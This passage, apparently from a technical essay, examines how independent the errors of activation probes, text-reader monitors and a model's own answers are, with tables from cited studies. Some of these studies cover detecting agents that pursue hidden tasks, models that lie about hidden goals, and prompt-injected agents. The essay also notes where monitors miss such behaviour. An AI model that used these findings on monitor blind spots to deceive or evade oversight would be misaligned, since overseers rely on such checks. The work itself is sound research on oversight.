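| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
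| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text reader | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and the rolling probe missed 3%, so at least 84% of the attacks were missed by the attention probe but caught by the rolling one. Some of this gap may come from where the cut-offs were set, since the rolling probe also raised more false alarms. Still, both probes used the same activations and training data. No classifier did best on every kind of prompt.

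Two classifiers can also have the same error rate but make different errors. The rolling probe and Gemini as text reader each missed 8.6% of the short attacks, but they may have missed the same attacks or entirely different ones.

Random starting weights affected error less than the type of probe did. Kramár and colleagues trained each type from 100 random starts. Choosing the start that did best on validation data lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. The best and worst types they compared this way, the rolling type and the linear mean probe, differed by about 4 points. Two runs of the same probe would therefore probably not be a good substitute for two kinds of probe.

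The type of probe may matter less with more training data. *Telling FIBS* compares four types, from averaged linear probes to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, all trained on 152,980 transcripts labelled for falsehoods. It tests how well they detect an AI agent pursuing a hidden task. On the larger models, the four types' AUROCs were mostly within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the two types that combine information across tokens and layers reached 0.98 and the averaged linear probes reached 0.89.

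All these probes learned from labels chosen independently of the monitored model's answers, so the comparisons don't show how much their errors would differ if they trained on those answers instead.

### What a text reader can add

The activations determine the text that a text reader sees, so the text contains no information that the activations lack. But the reader is a second language model, and its weights may hold knowledge that the first model's activations lack. If the first model never learned that grapefruit juice interacts with simvastatin, no probe can find that fact in its activations. A text reader that has learned it can read a question about whether the two interact and answer yes.

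Suppose this second model is also wrong on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and shares 50 of these mistakes with the first. The two then agree on 900 questions and are both right on 850. If we keep only the labels they agree on, the share of wrong labels falls from 10% to 5.6%. The 50 shared mistakes remain, and they may well be about a topic that both models learned from similar sources.

Activations can also reveal information that is missing from the text. In an experiment in *Telling FIBS*, two versions of a model both deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is true for one version and a lie for the other. A text reader has to give identical transcripts the same score, so it can do no better than chance, but a probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995. The models' output probabilities can also reveal this information, though. One simple measure compares the probabilities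 of "yes" and "no" after a question such as whether the last reply was truthful. Across eight models with hidden goals, it did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

Comparisons on ordinary tasks have had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* lists Parrack and colleagues (2025) among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text-only monitors. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), who found that access to a model's internals didn't help an AI agent that audits other models. In its own test on Qwen3.5-397B, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught more of the steps an agent took after beginning a hidden task than a text monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The main experiments don't combine probes with text monitors.

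### When combining them helps

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of probes and text readers in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B with synthetic conversations and tested them on six other data sets. The text readers were other language models, either fine-tuned on the same synthetic data or prompted with instructions.

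To combine the probe with a text reader, the researchers ranked all conversations by the probe's score, sent a chosen share from the uncertain middle of the ranking to the reader, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. With most readers, the combination had a higher average AUROC than either part alone, even when the reader was a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that alone did worse than the probe. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter reader working alone only matched a combination that used it for 40% of the conversations.

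McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the two methods make "different types of errors". Their results support only the weaker claim that the methods rank conversations differently. Averaging the methods' scores can improve the ranking just by reducing noise, and we can't tell from average AUROCs which mistakes the methods share.

The exception was the strongest text reader, Llama-3.3-70B, which was also the model whose activations the probe was reading. Combining it with the probe took less compute than using the reader alone but did no better. The reader may have had no new information to add, or it may already have been too accurate for the probe to improve.

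Kramár and colleagues got a more favourable result with a similar design. Their rolling attention probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, again the model the probe was reading. The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.6%) or Gemini alone (2.0%), at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost. Sending more prompts to Gemini eventually made the results worse, as expected if the probe correctly classified some clear cases that Gemini misclassified. But the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the advantage in accuracy is uncertain.

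### When combining them doesn't help

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compared text-only, activation and joint monitors on four tasks. One used the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. The other three were to predict whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in its data, and whether a web-browsing agent would fail at its task. The text monitor used only word statistics on the high-stakes task, but on the other three it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, which was larger than the model being monitored.

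The table shows the AUROCs.

| Task | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Refusals | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Failed web tasks | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

The joint monitor clearly beat the text monitor on the first two tasks. On high-stakes conversations, with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught 64% of cases, while the text monitor caught 38%. On the two agent tasks, Gao found no reliable gain over text. These tests were small, and only 38 cases in the hidden-instructions test contained an unsafe attempt, so the results can't rule out a modest benefit.

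The text monitor can improve the probe through co-training only if it adds something to the activations, and the evidence for that is weaker. Adding the text monitor noticeably raised the AUROC only on high-stakes conversations, where the text monitor was the simplest. On the three tasks where it used another language model's forecasts, the joint monitor did about as well as the activation monitor or slightly worse. So a text reader with its own knowledge can make different errors from a probe, but these experiments give little sign that adding such a reader improves on the probe alone.

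### Probes and the model's own confidence

One could pair a probe with the confidence shown in the model's outputs instead of with a separate text reader. Wang (2026) did this in *Confidently Wrong*, using questions that require a calculation from a company's financial reports. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered each question once with greedy decoding and eight more times with random sampling. Wang called the greedy answer confident if all eight samples matched it. On the larger benchmark, FinQA, between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong. A vote over more samples would not correct most of these mistakes.

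Wang compared a linear probe, trained on correct labels to tell right answers from wrong ones, with token probabilities and with the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. The table gives AUROCs on FinQA.

| Model | Confident answers: best output signal | Confident answers: probe | All answers: probe | All answers: probe and output signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.766 | 0.786 | 0.794 |
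| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.701 | 0.764 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.776 | 0.796 |

The probe was much better at finding repeated mistakes, especially when the model had found the right numbers but made a calculation or sign error. Adding the output signals to the probe helped a little for all three models on this benchmark, and for two of the three on a second benchmark, TAT-QA. The probe's score had only a weak to moderate rank correlation (0.28 to 0.48) with how often the samples agreed, so the two measure partly different things.

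However, some of the probe's success came from surface features of the text. In a pilot test, a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised network still reached 0.625. Among answers on which the samples differed, output signals were about as useful as the probe or better on TAT-QA. A two-stage procedure that first selected visibly uncertain answers and then applied the probe didn't reliably find more mistakes than the probe alone.

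These results also allow a rough estimate of how many repeated mistakes such a probe could correct, since reversing a wrong yes/no answer makes it right. Suppose the probe worked as well on yes/no questions as it did for Qwen3-8B on FinQA, and that about 230 of 1,000 confident answers were wrong. Of the 50 answers the probe rated most likely to be wrong, 79% would be wrong, so reversing them would correct about 40 mistakes and create about 10 new ones. Of the top 300, only 45% would be wrong, so reversing them would correct 135 mistakes and create 165. The probe could therefore improve the labels, but only if it were used to change a small share of them.

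Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report a more discouraging result. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result in the conversation with a wrong number. Linear probes detected the replacement with AUROCs above 0.98. But among the altered problems, the probes' scores didn't predict whether the wrong number would spoil a final answer that the model otherwise got right, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

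The models' stated confidence was no better. When asked for a score, they almost always chose one of the two extremes, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. Neither signal could have picked out reliable pseudo-labels for the other. But the probes had learned to recognise a wrong number in the conversation, and every problem in the second test contained one. A probe trained directly on whether the final answer was wrong might have done better.

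### From combining to teaching

Combining a probe and a text reader can be more accurate than using either alone, even if neither can safely provide training labels for the other. Suppose the text reader is often wrong about children's doses and the probe is often wrong about herbal remedies, but each has low confidence on its weak topic. Following whichever is more confident then works well on both topics. But if the probe trains on all of the reader's labels, it will learn the reader's mistakes about children's doses. Training it only on the reader's confident labels would prevent this, provided those labels are reliable.

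AUROC is a poor guide for co-training because it measures the whole ranking, while co-training uses only the highest and lowest scores. One of Gao's activation monitors for hidden instructions had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of the safe cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. For the main monitors, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20% on new data.

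Setting a reliable threshold also takes more trusted labels than the running example has. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent negative examples to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of negatives will score above a threshold. The expert's 12 labels include about six negatives. The web-browsing task had 23, so Gao's procedure set no threshold for it.

One could instead train the probe on an older task with plenty of labels. Wang trained on one financial benchmark and tested on the other. The AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the model's own output signals. McKenzie and colleagues had more success, with a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data sets unlike the synthetic one they trained on. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved their probes considerably. However, both studies kept the same task and changed only the material.

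The probes in *Telling FIBS* transferred further, from mostly artificial falsehoods to agents that worked on a hidden task. But they learned to detect statements a model believes are false. If a model answers no about simvastatin because it never learned of the interaction, it believes its answer, so we shouldn't expect such a probe to flag it.

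## How can the remaining independence be measured?

A probe may make different errors from its model, even though the model computes its answers from the activations the probe reads. If we have questions with known answers, we can count how many errors the two share. On a new task we have hardly any such questions, and the methods that don't need them assume much of the independence we want to measure.

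### Counting joint errors

Suppose we know the correct answers to all 1,000 questions in the running example and have trained a probe on other questions. We can then compare its errors with the model's in four steps:

1. Split the questions by their correct answer.
2. In each half, find the model's error rate e₁, the probe's error rate e₂, and the share e₁₂ of questions on which both are wrong.
3. Compare e₁₂ with e₁e₂, the share of joint errors we would expect if the errors were independent.
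4. Turn the difference into a correlation:

r = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)).

The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the probe is wrong on exactly the questions the model gets wrong. Suppose the counts are as follows, each split evenly between the two halves.

| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
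| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

In each half, e₁ is 0.1, e₂ is 0.12 and e₁₂ is 0.06. If the errors were independent, e₁₂ would be 0.012, or 12 joint errors in 1,000 questions instead of 60. Their correlation is 0.048 / 0.0975, or about 0.49.

Keeping only the labels on which the model and the probe agree doesn't remove their joint errors, so the share of wrong labels among those kept depends heavily on how their errors overlap.

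| Probe | Labels they agree on | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rate, independent errors | 804 | 12 (1.5%) |
| As counted above | 900 | 60 (6.7%) |
| Copying | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

This probe is still useful as a filter, since 6.7% is better than the model's own 10%, but it removes far fewer wrong labels than an independent probe would.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives an equivalent calculation using correct answers instead of errors. On questions whose correct answer is yes, the model and the probe both answer yes 84% of the time, and 0.84 − 0.9 × 0.88 is again 0.048.

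Counting shared errors across both halves of the questions together can be misleading. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 500 questions and no for another 500, and two classifiers both lean towards no. Each is wrong on 18% of the first half and 2% of the second, and within each half their errors are independent. They share about 16 errors, while their overall error rates of 10% would predict only 10 if their errors were independent across all 1,000 questions. The excess comes entirely from the shared leaning, which the co-training theorem allows.

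### How similar are errors in practice?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which other researchers had used to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from the share of questions on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for chance:

k = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

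In the running example, the observed share is 0.9 and the expected share is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804. So k is 0.096 / 0.196, or 0.49, almost the same as the correlation. The correction is needed because two independent classifiers that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes/no questions.

Their own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the probabilities that the models assign to the answers. Two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as nearly alike, even though they answer differently. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement, which error consistency doesn't. For yes/no answers without probabilities, the two measures are identical.

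Similarity measured before training helped predict how much one model learned from another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model gained more where its errors had been less similar to the weak model's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, and the correlation fell to −0.35 after they controlled for them. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

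Newer models follow this pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average correlation between the errors of the study's six frontier judges and those of five small open models was only 0.07. A small open model may therefore be a more independent partner for a frontier model than another frontier model is, although it is less accurate.

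Such correlations could arise because some questions are hard for every model, but when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the open models' errors, the correlation between the frontier judges hardly changed. For co-training, the cause matters less than the correlation, because mistakes that cluster on hard questions aren't random noise either if a probe can recognise those questions.

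Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a whole group is wrong together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine judges was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Anyone who combines several probes should therefore count the errors that all the probes share, as well as those that each pair shares.

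### How precise are the counts?

The probe in the example repeats 60 of the model's 100 mistakes. The 95% margin of error on this 60% is about 10 percentage points, which puts the correlation between roughly 0.39 and 0.59 if the two error rates stay fixed. Each half has only 50 mistakes, so the margin grows to 14 points.

The number of mistakes determines this precision. A model that is wrong on 1% of questions would have to answer 10,000 of them to make 100 mistakes. For the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation of 0.56 comes from 400 comparisons, but each judge made only about 32 mistakes, so the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

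Training several probes and adding up their answers doesn't solve this, because they all answer the same questions. Hossain and colleagues tested whether ten judges preferred one set of responses over another in samples of 100 comparisons. The preference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated each of the 1,000 votes as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they treated each comparison as one observation. Resampling whole questions, with all the classifiers' answers to each question kept together, gives a valid margin of error.

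Mistakes in the answer key create false joint errors, because two classifiers that are both right then count as both wrong. If 1% of the key's answers were wrong at random, two classifiers with independent errors at rates of 10% and 12% would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.06. This effect is larger for more accurate classifiers. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their reference labels and saw the average correlation rise only from 0.21 to 0.23, but the judges in that test were right only about 63% of the time.

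### Testing for copying

If the probe learned from the model's answers, we also want to know whether it copies them. The 60 repeated mistakes don't prove that it does, because some of those questions may be too hard for any probe to answer correctly from the activations.

Two comparison probes can separate hard questions from copying. One learns from the correct answers, as in the test for choosing a layer, and the other from correct answers of which a random 10% have been flipped. Both read the same activations and train on the same questions as the original probe. The flipped labels are as inaccurate as the model's answers, but their mistakes follow no pattern. With invented numbers, the result on the model's 100 mistakes might be:

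| Training labels | Mistakes repeated |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30 |
| Correct answers with 10% flipped at random | 35 |
| Model's answers | 60 |

About 30 of the repeated mistakes would then come from questions that are hard for this kind of probe, and another 5 from the general effect of noisy labels. The remaining 25 would come from the particular pattern of the model's mistakes, which is what copying means here. If the last two rows were about equal, the model's mistakes would act like random noise.

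Multiple-choice questions allow a sharper test because the probe and the model can choose different wrong answers. When both are wrong on a four-option question, a probe that picks at random among the wrong options would match the model's answer a third of the time, while a probe that copies the model would nearly always match it. A match rate somewhat above one third doesn't prove copying, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

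Goel, Strüber and colleagues did something close to this test in their experiments on strong models that learn from weaker ones. They trained one copy of each strong model on the weak model's labels and another on correct labels. On test questions that the weak model got wrong and the correct-label copy got right, the weak-label copy was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided most of those mistakes. On questions that the weak model got right and the correct-label copy got wrong, the weak-label copy was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned some things from the weak model that training on correct labels hadn't brought out. But these students were separate, larger models, so a probe on its teacher's own activations could well repeat more of its teacher's mistakes.

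### Checking expansion from a sample

A table of joint errors describes only one probe. Lang and colleagues also show how to test for expansion across the whole class of probes that training might produce. Expansion is the condition that the model's mistakes have enough correctly answered neighbours.

Of the 500 questions whose correct answer is yes, the model gets 450 right and 50 wrong. For each wrong one, we need a neighbour that the model gets right. Looking within the sample usually fails, because a few hundred questions may not contain a single pair of close rewordings, even if each question could be reworded in many ways. Lang and colleagues therefore generated the neighbours. For each film review that their two-word rule had mislabelled, they produced a paraphrase without "incredible" or "horrible", then had GPT-4 rewrite one sentence to include whichever word would lead to the correct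 label. For a language model, we could reword a question until the model answers it correctly.

The next step is to train a probe. Let U be the set of questions that the model gets right and on which the probe is also right and gives the same answer to all neighbours. The estimate of expansion is

ĉ = (share of the model's mistakes whose generated neighbour is in U) / (share of the model's right answers that are in U).

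Suppose U contains 432 of the 450 right answers, or 96%, and we find a rewording in U for 24 of the 50 mistakes, or 48%. Then ĉ is 0.48 / 0.96 = 0.5. We repeat this with probes trained on different samples and keep the lowest value, as Lang and colleagues did.

By the correction bound, a fully robust probe that disagrees with the model on 10% of the questions needs a value above about 0.53 to be guaranteed more accurate than the model. An estimate of 0.5 is just below that, but with only 50 mistakes, the margin of error on the 48% is 14 points, so even for this one probe the true value could be between about 0.36 and 0.64.

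The uncertainty is much larger when the estimate has to account for the worst probe in the class. Lang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unlikely to exceed the true value by more than an amount on the order of √(D/n), where n is the number of sampled mistakes and D is the VC dimension, which measures how many different sets of questions the probes can pick out. For linear probes with several thousand weights, D is probably in the thousands, so the bound guarantees nothing with 50 mistakes. They present the check as a way to gather evidence for their theory, not as a step in training.

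### Borrowing answers from another task

All of these measurements need hundreds of correct answers, but the expert has supplied only 12. As with choosing a layer, one could measure the correlation on an older subject that has an answer key and assume it will be similar on the new one.

Hossain and colleagues ran the same judges on two data sets, which provides a small test of this assumption. For the judges from three companies, the correlation carried over well, at 0.56 on the first data set and 0.60 on the second, but their average accuracy fell from 92% to 71%. If two such judges each had the average error rate, the labels they agreed on would be wrong about 5% of the time on the first data set and 25% of the time on the second. So even when the correlation transfers, we can't use it alone to judge how good the agreed labels are. For three Gemini models, the correlation also changed,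 from 0.42 to 0.32.

Other work on language models as judges also warns against reusing error rates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. It recommends calibrating each model-judge pair on correct answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction may not hold equally well for two models being compared. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another.

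Probes could have the same problem. A kind of probe that corrects scattered mistakes on an older subject may copy the mistakes on the new one if they are all about drug interactions, and we couldn't tell this from the older data.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends correcting a judge's results only where the calibration data cover the new setting, and auditing a random sample. In co-training, the most useful sample to audit comes from the labels on which the model and the probe agree, because we would keep those labels. In the running example, 6.7% of them are wrong. If the expert checked 12 of them at random, there would be a 44% chance of finding no mistakes. If the expert found none, up to 22% of the agreed labels could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. With 100 checks, the expert would find about seven mistakes, enough to see that the errors are not independent.

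### Estimating errors from agreement alone

Some methods estimate error rates without any correct answers. For yes/no questions, the rate a₁₂ at which two classifiers agree depends on their error rates in a simple way:

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

We can observe a₁₂ on unlabelled questions, but the three quantities on the right are unknown. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show that a third classifier solves the problem if all errors are independent. The joint error rate is then e₁e₂, and the equation becomes

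2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three classifiers give three such equations with three unknowns. Solving for the first classifier gives

1 − 2e₁ = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)],

provided that every classifier does better than guessing.

With nested views, these estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the third classifier is a text reader with an error rate of 10%, and its errors are independent of both the model's and the probe's. The model and the probe agree on 90% of the questions, the model and the reader on 82%, and the probe and the reader on 80.4%. The formula then gives:

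| Classifier | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 10% | 4% |
| Probe | 12% | 6% |
| Text reader | 10% | 15% |

The formula attributes all agreement to accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of the model and the probe. It gives the text reader the lowest estimate, although only the text reader's errors are independent of the others'. Anyone who trusted these estimates would give the text reader the least weight.

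Platanios and colleagues also have a method for dependent errors. N classifiers have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. The method chooses the one with the least dependence. This doesn't help in our case with three classifiers, because it would choose the estimates in the table, which fit all the agreement rates with no dependence.

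With four or more classifiers, the estimates were sometimes very accurate. One test used four classifiers that decide whether a phrase belongs to a category, such as whether Monongahela is a river. They relied on different clues, such as the spelling of the phrase or the verbs that occur with it, but their errors were far from independent. The average of |e₁₂/(e₁e₂) − 1| over all pairs was 8.2, compared with 0 for independent errors and 4 for the model and the probe in the example. Estimates that assumed independence and used three of the classifiers were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The method for dependent errors used all four and was off by 0.5. In a second test, on brain scans, this method was off by 11 points with four classifiers and by 4.4 with eight.

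Two papers criticize these methods. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general agreement equations but calls their solution for independent classifiers logically inconsistent. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, report that earlier estimates of label noise were far from what they observed when a strong model learned from a weak one, and blame the assumption that models or examples are independent.

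A fourth classifier does make it possible to test for independence without labels. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the fact that under independence the covariances between different classifiers follow a simple pattern, in which each is a product of one number per classifier. If half of the correct answers are yes and each classifier is equally accurate on both halves, 2a − 1 is such a covariance. Write q₁₂ for this value for classifiers 1 and 2. Independence then requires

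q₁₂ · q₃₄ = q₁₃ · q₂₄.

Suppose we add a second text reader, also with a 10% error rate and independent errors. With the model as classifier 1, the probe as 2 and the readers as 3 and 4, the left side is 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51 and the right side is 0.64 × 0.608 = 0.39. The gap shows that some errors are dependent, but not whether the model and the probe share errors or the two readers do. The test also misses dependence that affects all pairs alike, so four identical copies of one classifier would pass it.

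Logical constraints provide further information, and *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), a later work with the same main title as the one by Platanios and colleagues, builds them into its estimates. If a classifier says both that grapefruit juice interacts with simvastatin and that the two are safe to combine, at least one answer is wrong. But a model that says they don't interact and are safe to combine will pass this check, even though both answers are wrong.

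Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extend label-free estimation to classifiers that output probabilities, and to test data very different from the training data. They assume three views that are independent given the label. They note that exact estimation is impossible with only two, though Dasgupta and colleagues' agreement bound still gives an upper limit for yes/no errors. Their experiment combined three random images of the same handwritten digit into one, taking every third pixel from each, so the assumption held by construction. The estimates were accurate, but the experiment did not test whether real views are independent. They leave open how much dependence the method can tolerate.

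They offer one way to relax the assumption. The views may depend on each other given the label, as long as they are independent given some finer classification, such as the label together with the topic, and each view carries enough information to tell all the finer classes apart statistically. Greedy one-token answers can't meet this requirement. By the earlier proof, the answer is independent of the activations given the finer class only if that class determines the answer. If the model makes mistakes both when the correct answer is "yes" and when it is "no", there must be at least four classes, one for each combination of correct answer and given answer, but a one-token "yes" or "no" can distinguish only two.
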